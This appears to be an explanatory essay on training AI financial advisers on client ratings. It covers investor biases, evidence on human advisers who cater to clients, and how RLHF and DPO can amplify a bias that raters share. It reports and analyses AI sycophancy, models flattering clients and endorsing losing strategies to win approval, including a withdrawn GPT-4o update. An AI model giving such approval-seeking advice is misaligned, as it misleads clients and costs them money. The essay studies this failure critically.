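# When client approval and client welfare diverge: training AI financial advisers on lay feedback

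## Client approval, client welfare and how a model learns from ratings

An AI financial adviser is a program that answers questions about saving and investing and, in some products, places trades for the client. Many of the newest run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers shape these models partly through human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. This works well enough for many uses, since people can usually tell whether a recipe came out or a spreadsheet formula runs. Good investment advice is harder to recognize because investors make well-documented mistakes, the results of advice arrive late and depend partly on luck, and an answer that endorses a mistake can be very pleasant to read.

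Suppose a client bought 200 shares in one company at $50 each. They are now worth $30 each, or $6,000 in total, which is 40% of the client's savings. The rest is in a savings account. The client wants to keep the shares until they get back to $50 and asks an AI adviser whether that is sensible. In one possible reply, the adviser praises the client's patience and mentions good companies that recovered from bad years. In another, it explains that the purchase price does not affect what the share price will do next, that having 40% of savings in one company is a lot of avoidable risk, and that the useful question is whether the client would put $6,000 into this company today. The client gives the reassuring reply a thumbs-up and the correcting reply a thumbs-down.

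The client would still be better off with the correction, because a broad fund offers about the same expected return as one ordinary share, with far less risk. This judgement rests on what anyone could know on the day, and the share may still double. The wish to hold on is an example of the disposition effect, investors' common tendency to sell assets that have gained and keep assets that have lost.

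Here, approval means any favourable signal a client gives about advice, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a preferred answer or continued use. Welfare means how well the client's life goes by the client's own informed and considered aims. A client who understands the risk but keeps shares in a company because a grandparent founded it may therefore be making no mistake. Lay feedback means judgements of a model's answers by people without expertise in the subject, which includes most clients' ratings of financial advice.

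When training on approval goes wrong, the model is likely to become sycophantic, which means it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that human feedback can encourage sycophancy and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

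### Four things that "what the client prefers" can mean

A thumbs-up shows that the client was satisfied at the time. The client gives it before the advice has had any consequences, so it can only reflect how the answer reads, such as whether it is clear, has a pleasant tone or agrees with the client. That may be enough for a factual question the client can check, but for the losing share it leaves out nearly everything that matters.

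Actual choice is whether the client sells, holds, or comes back next week with another question. Economists tend to trust choices more than ratings because choices have consequences for the person making them. But a choice can reflect a client's misunderstanding as well as their aim, and it also reflects price and convenience. Inferring trust from use would have ranked sources of financial advice wrongly in a Gallup poll described in The Commercial Record's *Adults using AI for financial help but few trust it* (2026). About eight in ten American adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only about a third of those who had sought financial advice had gone to one, while 73% had relied on their own internet research.

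Later endorsement is the client's judgement after reflection, or after seeing how things turned out. It comes closest to the definition of welfare, and it can reverse an earlier choice. Sharma and colleagues describe people who sent personal messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In investing, though, this later judgement also depends on luck. If the share climbs back to $50, the client will probably thank the adviser who offered reassurance. A client who never sees what a spread of investments would have earned has little to compare the result with.

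Measured financial benefit doesn't depend on the client's opinion, but it leaves out what the money is for. An allocation that looks excellent on paper does a client no good if it causes sleepless nights and a panicked sale in the next crash. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports research by Gallup and the brokerage Edward Jones which found that income and net worth did not fully explain who felt their finances supported the life they wanted.

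In the example, reassurance does better than correction when judged by the thumbs-up or the decision to hold, but worse when judged by expected financial benefit. The later verdict depends on how the share price moves.

### How household finance measures benefit

Clients can know a fund's fees in advance and pay them whatever the market does. A fee of 1% a year reduces the final sum after thirty years by about a quarter, compared with an otherwise identical fund that charges nothing.

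Diversification is how widely the client's money is spread. One company's share price can move sharply because of its own fortunes while the overall market is flat, and a client who holds shares in hundreds of companies avoids most of that movement. Simple measures count the holdings or take the weight of the largest one. Better measures estimate how much of the portfolio's volatility comes from particular companies rather than the market.

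Return loss is the expected yearly return an investor forgoes through poor diversification at a given level of risk. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the client's single share and a global index fund (a fund that holds thousands of companies) both have an expected return six percentage points above the savings account. The share's yearly return typically strays from its average by 30 points and the fund's by 16. With 40% of the money in the share, the client's whole portfolio has an expected return 2.4 points above the savings account and a typical swing of 12 points. For the same swing, the client could put 75% into the fund (75% of 16 is 12) and expect 4.5 points above the savings account. The return loss is therefore 2.1 points a year, or about $315 on savings of $15,000. The expected returns have to come from a model of how markets reward risk, so the estimate depends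 on the accuracy of that model.

An investment is suitable if it fits the client's circumstances, including when they will need the money, how secure their income is and how large a loss they could bear. Regulators in many countries hold human advisers to some version of this test. Judging suitability requires facts about the client that may not come up in a short chat, and competent advisers can disagree about it.

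None of these measures includes what the client's investments went on to earn. One client's realised return is a poor guide to the quality of the advice behind it. Over a year or two, luck moves a portfolio by much more than good advice does, and in a bull market every adviser who told people to buy looks good. Average returns over many clients are a better guide, provided there is a fair comparison group.

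### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard method for turning human judgements into model behaviour. It begins with a model that already writes fluently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes first training such a model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Feedback comes after this step.

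Developers collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, written r, so that the scores fit the raters' picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

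The predicted split among raters depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores imply an even split, and a gap of 2 implies that about 88% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the reassuring reply about the losing share to the correcting one, the best-fitting score for the reassuring reply is about 0.85 higher.

That 0.85 is unrelated to money. The formula bases the gap between two answers' scores on how often raters chose one over the other. So 70 people who slightly prefer reassurance outweigh 30 whom the correction would have saved from a serious loss. The reward model also has to score answers no rater saw, and it does this using features that winning answers tended to have. If answers that agreed with the user won often enough, agreement can raise an answer's score even on pension or tax questions that were not in the comparisons.

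In the optimisation step the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the new model moves away from the one it started from. Training then maximises

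average score − beta × distance from the starting model

where beta is the penalty's weight. A small beta lets the scores pull the model further, and with them any bias that raters share.

Direct preference optimisation achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with beta times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's current probability under the main model divided by its probability when training began. Fitting the formula to the comparisons therefore changes the main model directly. The raters' mistakes enter training just as they do in RLHF, because the comparisons are the same.

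With thumbs data, users mark a single answer up or down instead of comparing two, and most users mark nothing. A developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use that prediction as one more score. Unlike a hired rater comparing two answers about a stranger's losing share, the client has a loss to face, so the client's rating is unlikely to be more detached.

Current models learn from more than approval. When OpenAI chooses reward signals, it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, as well as whether users like them. Sharma and colleagues add that developers now often train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, though human feedback is still central.

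### Who uses AI for financial advice, and whether their ratings train it

Estimates of how many people take money questions to AI range from about one in seven to four in five, depending on whom pollsters asked and what they asked about. At the low end, Kemp reports that 18% of American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. Three quarters of adults had sought guidance, so those who used AI made up roughly 14% of all adults. In YouGov's *DIY investors: are Americans using AI tools to make investment decisions*, 14% of Americans who invest without an adviser used AI to learn about products or strategies.

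Other surveys give much higher figures. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) found that 49% of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries used AI for savings and investment decisions within six months. A TD Bank survey of 2,500 consumers, covered in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, put the figure at 55%. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) found that three in four investors ask AI investing questions, and that 86% of those who do have made an investing decision based on what it told them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking of it. Its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help.

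SoFi, EY and TD Bank all sell services in or around finance. Far more people will answer yes to a question broad enough to include looking up a term than to one about advice. For the American public, the Gallup figure deserves the most weight because, according to The Commercial Record, it is based on 5,075 adults from a panel designed to represent the population. It dates from March and April 2026, before the year's largest product launches.

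One of those was a finance service inside ChatGPT, which opened to some paying American users in May. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT about money, including budgeting. Users can link their accounts, which lets ChatGPT read their balances, investments and debts but not move money. OpenAI says the service does not replace professional advice.

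Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, has gone further with Robinhood Agents, which place trades from a dedicated account. Clients choose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and approve each trade unless they switch that setting off. In late September, Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that access would begin that week, whereas Robinhood (2026) said "coming soon". Roberts also reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase let clients connect their own agents, and that Robinhood does not regard hosting agents as giving financial advice. In Britain, the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but 44% of the people it surveyed believed AI-generated financial information is regulated.

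Company policies permit training on these clients' ratings. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, and the same setting covers conversations about linked accounts. But under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation can still be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to keep a rated conversation for up to five years and train on it, after separating it from the user's identity.

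OpenAI has confirmed that it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. Before a launch, OpenAI also tests a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it. Approval can therefore determine which model clients get even when it wasn't used in training.

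There is no public information on how much weight ratings carry in the models now answering financial questions. OpenAI had more than 50 finance professionals help evaluate answers for the ChatGPT finance service. Their grades are expert rather than lay feedback, and OpenAI describes them as a way to measure quality without saying whether it also used them for training. Robinhood's case is even less clear. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers that use its models through its programming interface. If Robinhood connects on those terms, a client's feedback on an agent's trade would not enter OpenAI's training data, though Robinhood could still use it to adjust the agent's instructions.

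## Investor mistakes, and how human advisers respond to them

Economists who study brokerage and tax records have found that many investors make mistakes in the same direction. If the mistakes were random, clients' ratings would do a model little harm, because people who want to sell too early would offset people who want to hold too long. The best-known measurements use data from between 1987 and 2013 and describe people who invested without AI, but they are still the main evidence on which mistakes clients bring to an adviser and what advisers do about them.

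### Five common mistakes

Many investors behave like the client in the earlier example, who wants to keep a fallen share until it gets back to $50. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, looked for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and hold losers, in the trading records of 10,000 accounts at a large American discount brokerage. Counting sales would not have been enough, because after a good year investors own more winners than losers and would sell more winners even if they chose at random.

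The encyclopedia article *Disposition effect* describes how Odean allowed for this. He sorted each investor's shares into gains and losses by comparing the current price with the purchase price, and then worked out what fraction of each group the investor sold that day:

proportion of gains realised = gains sold / (gains sold + gains kept)

proportion of losses realised = losses sold / (losses sold + losses kept)

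Suppose an investor owns shares in ten companies. Six of the holdings are up and four are down, and the investor sells two of the winners and one of the losers. The investor has realised 2/6, or 33%, of the gains and 1/4, or 25%, of the losses, and so has sold a larger share of the winners. The investors Odean studied realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a winner as a loser.

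Odean found that neither portfolio rebalancing nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares explained this pattern. Later returns didn't justify it either, since the winners investors sold beat the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the next year. In a taxable account, the habit also raises the tax bill, because a realised gain is taxable while a realised loss can reduce tax.

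It is less clear why investors sell winning shares sooner than losing ones. One explanation is prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel the losses more strongly. Ignatius (1999), summarising Odean's study, notes that Odean used the purchase price as the reference point, but also that investors may believe today's losers will soon do better than today's winners. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, doubt that a dislike of realising losses explains much. If it did, sales should jump as soon as a share moves into profit, but they found little sign of such a jump. Investors became more likely to sell as a share's price moved further from what they had paid, in either direction. Among shares they had held for a short time, they were much more likely to sell big losers than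 small ones.

Evidence can correct a client's false belief that a losing investment will rebound. But a client who hates taking a loss may dislike the correction even after accepting that it is right, whether or not that dislike counts as a mistake.

Overtrading has a clearer cost. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount brokerage from 1991 to 1996. The average household replaced about three quarters of its portfolio each year and earned 16.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned 11.4%. At that rate, $10,000 grows to about $19,100 in six years, compared with $26,900 at the market's rate. LeCompte, in *The Lure of Trading?*, reports larger shortfalls after adjustment for the kinds of shares these households bought: 3.7 percentage points a year for individual investors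 overall and 10.3 for the most active fifth.

Barber and Odean found that households that traded often earned nearly the same returns before costs as those that did not, so the gap in their net returns came from commissions and other trading costs. They attribute the frequent trading to overconfidence, since investors who overrate their judgement will see profitable trades that aren't there. Many American brokers have since dropped commissions, so the same habit probably costs less now. Individual investors have also done badly in Taiwan, where they lost 3.8% a year and did worse than any other group in the market, according to research cited by Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues in *Good Financial Advice*.

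Under-diversification seems to be a serious problem for a few people and a small one for most. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or out*, used Swedish records that list each household's individual holdings. They compared portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above the rate on safe savings, divided by its volatility. The return loss follows directly:

return loss = portfolio's volatility × (benchmark's Sharpe ratio − portfolio's Sharpe ratio)

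For the client with 40% of savings in one share, that is 12 × (6/16 − 6/30) = 2.1 points a year, the same as before.

A few Swedish households were very poorly diversified, but most had a better Sharpe ratio than the Swedish stock index because they also held foreign investments, often through funds. Financially sophisticated households invested more efficiently but had higher return losses. This can happen because return loss is the gap between the benchmark's Sharpe ratio and the portfolio's, multiplied by the portfolio's volatility. For example, a cautious beginner with a Sharpe ratio 0.15 below the benchmark and a volatility of 4 percentage points loses 0.6 points a year. A more skilled investor who is only 0.10 below the benchmark but has a volatility of 15 points loses 1.5. An AI adviser that encouraged clients to take more risk without improving their diversification would also raise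 their return loss.

Costain (2007), in a discussion of *Down or Out*, points out that the Swedish records leave out pensions, so a household that looks badly diversified may have a well-diversified pension.

Home bias, the tendency to hold too much of one's money in one's own country, is difficult to separate from other kinds of poor diversification. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) offers a rough way to do it. The paper uses records from 1999 to 2013 for almost 500,000 clients of two Canadian firms that sell mutual funds through advisers. It measures each client's avoidable volatility, meaning how far their returns strayed from what the market's movements would predict. The average was 7.3 points a year compared with a world index and 6.9 compared with a Canadian index. If home bias had been the main problem, switching to the Canadian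 index would have removed much more of the volatility. Some of the home bias was also involuntary, because until 2005 Canada limited foreign investments to 30% of registered retirement savings.

Linnainmaa and colleagues used the same records to measure return chasing, which means buying whatever has recently gone up. They ranked all funds by their return over the previous year and found that clients' purchases averaged the 60th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from choosing at random. This tilt is mild, but all of these clients had an adviser, so it may not describe people who choose funds on their own.

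### Advice that clients would probably overrate

None of these studies asked investors to rate advice, so the second column of the table contains predictions. These predictions assume that people tend to approve of advice that matches what they already do. The third column gives a reason why the behaviour might not be a mistake for a particular client.

| Habit | Advice the client would probably rate too high | When it could be a real preference |
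|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect | Keep the losing share until it recovers; sell the winner to lock in the gain | The client knows the cost and would still pay it to avoid taking a loss |
| Overtrading | Frequent, specific trade ideas, in preference to "leave it alone" | Trading is a hobby, with money the client can afford to lose |
| Under-diversification | Praise for a large stake in a company the client knows well | The client values owning part of that company |
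| Home bias | A portfolio made up of familiar domestic companies | The client will spend the money at home, or wants to keep pace with the neighbours |
| Return chasing | Buy the fund that did best last year | Unlikely, unless the client enjoys owning popular investments |

Return chasing is the hardest mistake to defend as a preference. A person who buys last year's best fund usually wants high returns next year and is mistaken about how to get them. Home bias is much more ambiguous. An adviser could recommend a mostly domestic portfolio because the client is nervous about foreign companies, or because the client has a mortgage and school fees in the local currency. The client might give the recommendation a thumbs-up in either case.

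The predictions also differ in how much harm they imply. Return losses are small for most Swedish households, so an adviser who accepted how they diversify would cost them little. The same adviser could do a lot of damage to someone with most of their savings in one company, and an average over all clients would not show this.

### How trust helps clients, and why it pays to pander

Human advisers have always depended on approval, since a client who dislikes the advice can leave. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) model this relationship to explain why people keep paying for advice even though they often do worse than a cheap index fund, by about 2% a year in some studies that count all the fees. In the model, clients are buying peace of mind. Many people are too anxious to invest on their own, much as they would be too anxious to treat their own illness, and an adviser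 they trust makes risk feel bearable.

The client in the model divides their savings between a safe account and a risky fund. R is the fund's expected return above the safe rate, V is the variance of its return, f is the adviser's fee and a is how anxious the client feels about taking risk with this adviser. The client weighs expected return against a/2 times the variance of the whole portfolio, and the best share of savings to put in the fund is

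x = (R − f) / (a × V)

More trust lowers a, so the client puts more money in the fund. For the index fund in the earlier example, R is 6 points and a typical swing is 16 points, so V is 0.0256. If a is 4 and the fee is 1.5 points, the client puts about 44% of their savings into the fund and can expect to earn about 2 points a year more on their total savings than if they kept everything in the savings account. The money in the fund trails the market by the 1.5-point fee, but the client is still better off than without the adviser.

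The client could do better still by buying the fund alone, but the basic model assumes they are too anxious to do so. Gennaioli and colleagues say their results need only the weaker assumption that people take more risk with an adviser than without one. Weber, Germann and Loos tested that assumption in a laboratory in *Trust and Delegated Investing*. Participants first played a game that measured how trustworthy their potential money managers were. They then took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy managers, even when those managers charged more.

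The benefit of persuading a nervous client to invest depends on how well the client would then invest. *Down or Out* (Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, 2006), an earlier version of the Swedish study, found that the cost of staying out of risky assets falls by almost half if one assumes that the people staying out would have invested inefficiently. So an adviser who gets a nervous client to invest does them some good even with a mediocre portfolio, though less than textbook finance would suggest.

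Trust also lets advisers charge more. In the model there are two advisers, and each client trusts one of them at least as much as the other. The fee that results from competition is

f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

where θ runs from 0, when everyone trusts the two advisers equally, to 1, when the differences in trust vary most. At 0 the advisers undercut each other until the fee disappears. At 1 they keep a quarter of the expected return above the safe rate, which is where the fee of 1.5 points came from.

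So far the client has had accurate beliefs. Now suppose there are two equally volatile funds. One is popular after a good run and will earn 4 points above the safe rate, while the other is out of fashion and will earn 6. The client believes that the popular fund will earn 8 and the unfashionable one 2. Clients act on their beliefs, so advisers can charge a quarter of the *believed* excess return, which is 2 points on the popular fund and 0.5 on the other. The client's beliefs also determine the split, so 80% of the money invested goes to the popular fund.

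| | Client's mistaken beliefs | Corrected beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the popular fund | 80% | 40% |
| Expected return before fees | 4.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Adviser's fees | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Expected return after fees | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |

The adviser would lose almost a quarter of the fees by correcting the client. In general, the adviser's profit from a fund grows with the square of the return the client expects, because a more optimistic client both invests more and accepts a higher fee. The adviser therefore gains more when a client overestimates one fund's return than they lose when the client underestimates another's by the same amount.

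An adviser might still recommend the unfashionable fund to build a reputation for good results. Gennaioli and colleagues add a second period to the model to see when this would happen. If all clients trust both advisers equally, fees are zero, so an adviser gives up no current income by going against the crowd, and the two advisers never both pander. At the other extreme, where clients never leave the adviser they trust, both pander if they care little enough about future income or if clients cannot easily tell skill from luck.

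Clients usually can't tell an adviser's skill from luck. In the model, the share of a surprising result that they attribute to skill is the variance of skill divided by the combined variance of skill and luck. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points a year for skill and 10 for luck, that share is 4/104, or about 4%. An adviser whose clients earn 5 points less than they expected then loses only about 0.2 points of reputation. A thumbs-up given on the day of the advice can't reflect even this small loss of reputation, because the results aren't known yet.

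### Catering, commissions and sincere error

An adviser who recommends last year's best-performing fund, with its high fee, may be catering (telling the client what they want to hear). The adviser may also have a conflict of interest because the fund pays a commission, or may sincerely believe the fund is good. The recommendation is the same in each case, so researchers have had to find situations in which the three motives would lead to different advice.

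For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained visitors to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected return chasing, which benefits advisers financially because it gives them something to sell. Others held a lot of the client's employer's stock, or a diversified set of very cheap index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much.

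The advisers generally failed to correct the visitors' biases, and they encouraged return chasing. They also pushed visitors who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio towards actively managed funds with higher fees. Catering could explain the first pattern but not the second, because an adviser who only wanted to please would have complimented these visitors on their index funds and recommended no changes. The advisers seem to have agreed with clients mainly when it paid, so the audit is better evidence of conflicts of interest than of catering. The audit is limited here because a visitor acting out a script has no real attachment to the portfolio, and an adviser may sense that criticising it carries little risk.

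Evidence from a large German bank also suggests that commissions influence advice. *Trading on Advice* (Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, 2010) found that clients who said they relied heavily on their adviser traded substantially more than other clients. They were also more likely to buy the products that salespeople had an incentive to sell. Some of this could be because people who like trading also like talking to advisers.

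The strongest evidence for sincere error comes from the Canadian records, which cover the advisers' own investments as well as their clients'. Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021) published the finished study, whose main result is that advisers typically invest their own money just as they tell clients to. The 2018 draft compares 3,276 advisers with their clients:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
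| Average rank of purchased funds by last year's return | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Share in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary taxable accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly fund expenses | 2.36% | 2.43% |

Both groups trailed comparable passive investments by about 3 percentage points a year after fees.

The advisers probably did not buy these funds to persuade their clients, because clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to reveal it. Linnainmaa and colleagues also followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, most of whom kept an account at the firm. With no clients left to persuade, these former advisers still bought actively managed funds with above-average recent returns, and the funds they chose were no cheaper for their type. While they were working, advisers believed in the strategy even more than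 their clients did, and they would have earned about 0.75 points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

Linnainmaa and colleagues also used a natural experiment to test whether advisers influenced clients or catered to them. They looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Few of these clients chose their next adviser, since 85% stayed with the firm and 87% of those moved together to the same replacement. If advisers mostly catered to clients, these clients would go on investing as before and the new adviser would adapt to them. Before the move, about 1% of a client's fund purchases coincided with one by their future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap more than quadrupled. Clients' own habits continued to matter, but much of the influence ran from the adviser to the client.

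Even when advisers sincerely believe in their bad advice, client approval may still play a role, because clients decide which advisers stay in business. The Canadian firms did little to screen advisers beyond checking their licences. About 19% of advisers with five clients or fewer left each year, compared with about 1% of those with more than 100. Clients didn't favour the better advisers, since advisers who bought expensive, poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues. In a statement to the US Congress, Schoar said that honest advisers may struggle when many clients know little about finance and rivals can attract them with exaggerated claims.

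A market like this could fill up with advisers who sincerely hold popular but mistaken beliefs, even if none of them tried to please clients. This selection process is the closest human parallel to training on ratings, but the Canadian evidence for it is mixed. If clients had been steadily driving out advisers who disagreed with them, average behaviour should have drifted over advisers' careers. Linnainmaa and colleagues found no clear trend in return chasing, fees or diversification over the first ten years.

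Advisers can also correct mistakes. Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases*, found that advisers at a large Swiss bank reduced some of their clients' biases. But they made their clients' share trading less profitable overall, because the rest of their advice lost clients more than they gained from having fewer biases. Robo-advisers (automated services that manage portfolios by fixed rules) have also reduced some of their clients' biases.

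The causes call for different remedies. Britain and Australia have banned commissions, which addresses conflicts of interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft of the Canadian study, found that such conflicts matter, since advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But it traced most of the differences in advisers' pay to differences in their beliefs, and a ban on commissions won't change the advice of advisers who invest their own savings the same way. Better training or stricter licensing might, if regulators could agree on what good advice is. An AI adviser that earns no commission can still cater to its clients if its developer trains it on their ratings, and it can still repeat popular mistakes from its training text.

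Investors may not want advice even when it is free of all three problems. For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest brokerages to offer unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. Only about 5% accepted, and they were more often male, older, wealthier and more experienced. The customers who most needed help were the least likely to accept. Those who did accept hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios became only slightly more efficient.

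These customers already traded for themselves, so they may have been unusually reluctant to listen. Some may have suspected a sales pitch or not wanted to make the effort. But Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that customers who accepted the offer of free advice would have benefited from following it. A brokerage that judged the service by how many customers signed up or followed its recommendations would have scrapped it.

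## How training on ratings magnifies a bias that raters share

If slightly more than half of raters prefer reassurance to correction, a model trained on their comparisons can learn to reassure clients almost every time. This can happen even if the reward model predicts the raters' preferences accurately, because the KL penalty and its weight relative to the reward score are enough to produce the effect.

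### From a 60–40 preference to near-uniform behaviour

Take the client who wants to hold a losing share until it recovers, and suppose the model can give only two answers, reassurance or correction. The starting model reassures with probability p, and training changes this to q. The reward model scores reassurance higher than correction by a gap g, and beta is the weight of the KL penalty. Training then looks for the q that maximises

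q × g − beta × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the average score, leaving out a constant, and the square bracket is the KL distance from the starting model. At the best q, the extra score from slightly more reassurance exactly equals the extra penalty. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(g/beta)

So training multiplies the odds of reassurance by exp(g/beta). The same result holds when there are many possible answers. For any answer y to a given question, the best trained model has

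new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

where r(y) is the reward model's score for y, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, explains it to economists as a version of the logit model of choice, in which beta determines how closely the choices follow the scores.

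If the starting model reassures clients 30% of the time and 60 of every 100 raters prefer reassurance, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

| Beta | Odds of reassurance multiplied by | Reassurance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% |

The multiplier is the raters' odds, 60 to 40, raised to the power 1/beta. A beta of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the 40% of raters who preferred correction would also get reassurance nearly every time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, and reports that developers typically choose a beta between 0.01 and 0.1.

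The starting model's habits also persist through training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the starting model never gives an answer, training with a KL penalty can't introduce it, whatever raters prefer. In finance, answers that the starting model gives only rarely could matter more. If a model had picked up a popular investment mistake from its training text and reassured clients who made it 99% of the time, raters who preferred correction 60 to 40 would only bring that down to 98.5% at a beta of 1.

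These figures describe the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. The ideal solution is not always more uniform than the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this depends on the reward, the starting model and the human preferences used for comparison. At a beta of 1, for example, the model in the table reassures less often than the raters would like.

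In one study, actual training changed models much less than readers might expect from the table. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was still growing, having risen from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end.

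### Why more raters don't cancel a shared mistake

A small beta can also make a model better than its raters, because training then works like a majority vote in which the raters' separate errors cancel out. Suppose every rater would prefer the correction after reading both answers carefully, but each has a separate 40% chance of misreading them or clicking the wrong one. Of 1,000 raters, about 600 will choose the correction, typically give or take 15. At a beta of 0.1, the trained model then reassures less than 1% of the time.

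Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic. Its raters disagree with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random, so overweighting the majority can be useful with data like these.

This magnification is harmful when most raters share a mistake. If 60% of raters believe that fallen shares usually recover, about 60% will choose reassurance whether the developer asks a thousand people or a million. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that percentage more precise, and at a beta of 0.1 the trained model still gives reassurance 96% of the time.

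Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish two ways that raters can share errors. Errors that lean in the same direction survive averaging even if the raters never influence each other. Correlation between raters makes a large sample less informative than it looks. In their illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, so a developer who treated them as 1,000 independent opinions would be far too confident in the result.

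They worry that stressful working conditions might change what paid raters prefer. They have not measured this effect, which they offer as a hypothesis, but the arithmetic also applies to investors who share a bad rule. Suppose a fifth of comparisons come from people whose mistaken belief makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose reassurance. The overall preference for reassurance then moves by only 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. At a beta of 0.1, that shift would raise the share of the model's answers that are reassuring from 30% to 59%.

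Methods for cleaning up noisy comparisons don't remove a bias that raters share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction to direct preference optimisation for cases where every label has the same known chance of being reversed. If that chance is 10%, a true preference of 60–40 shows up as 58–42, and the correction recovers the original split. But mistaken investors really did prefer the reassuring answer they chose, so the correction would only recover their mistake more accurately. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also points out that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous questions. Many investment questions are both, so it is unrealistic to assume a single error rate.

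Training a separate model on each client's own ratings would change which errors cancel. In a large pool, one client's enthusiasm for gold offsets another's fear of it, but a personal model has no such offset. The client's occasional slips still average out over many ratings, but a lasting belief does not, because it affects all of them.

If one client chooses reassurance over correction nine times out of ten and another chooses correction just as often, a model trained equally on both would keep reassuring each of them 30% of the time. If each client had a personal model trained with a beta of 1, the first would get reassurance 79% of the time and the second less than 5%. Personal training would protect the second client from other people's mistakes, but the first client, who needs correction, would lose most of it.

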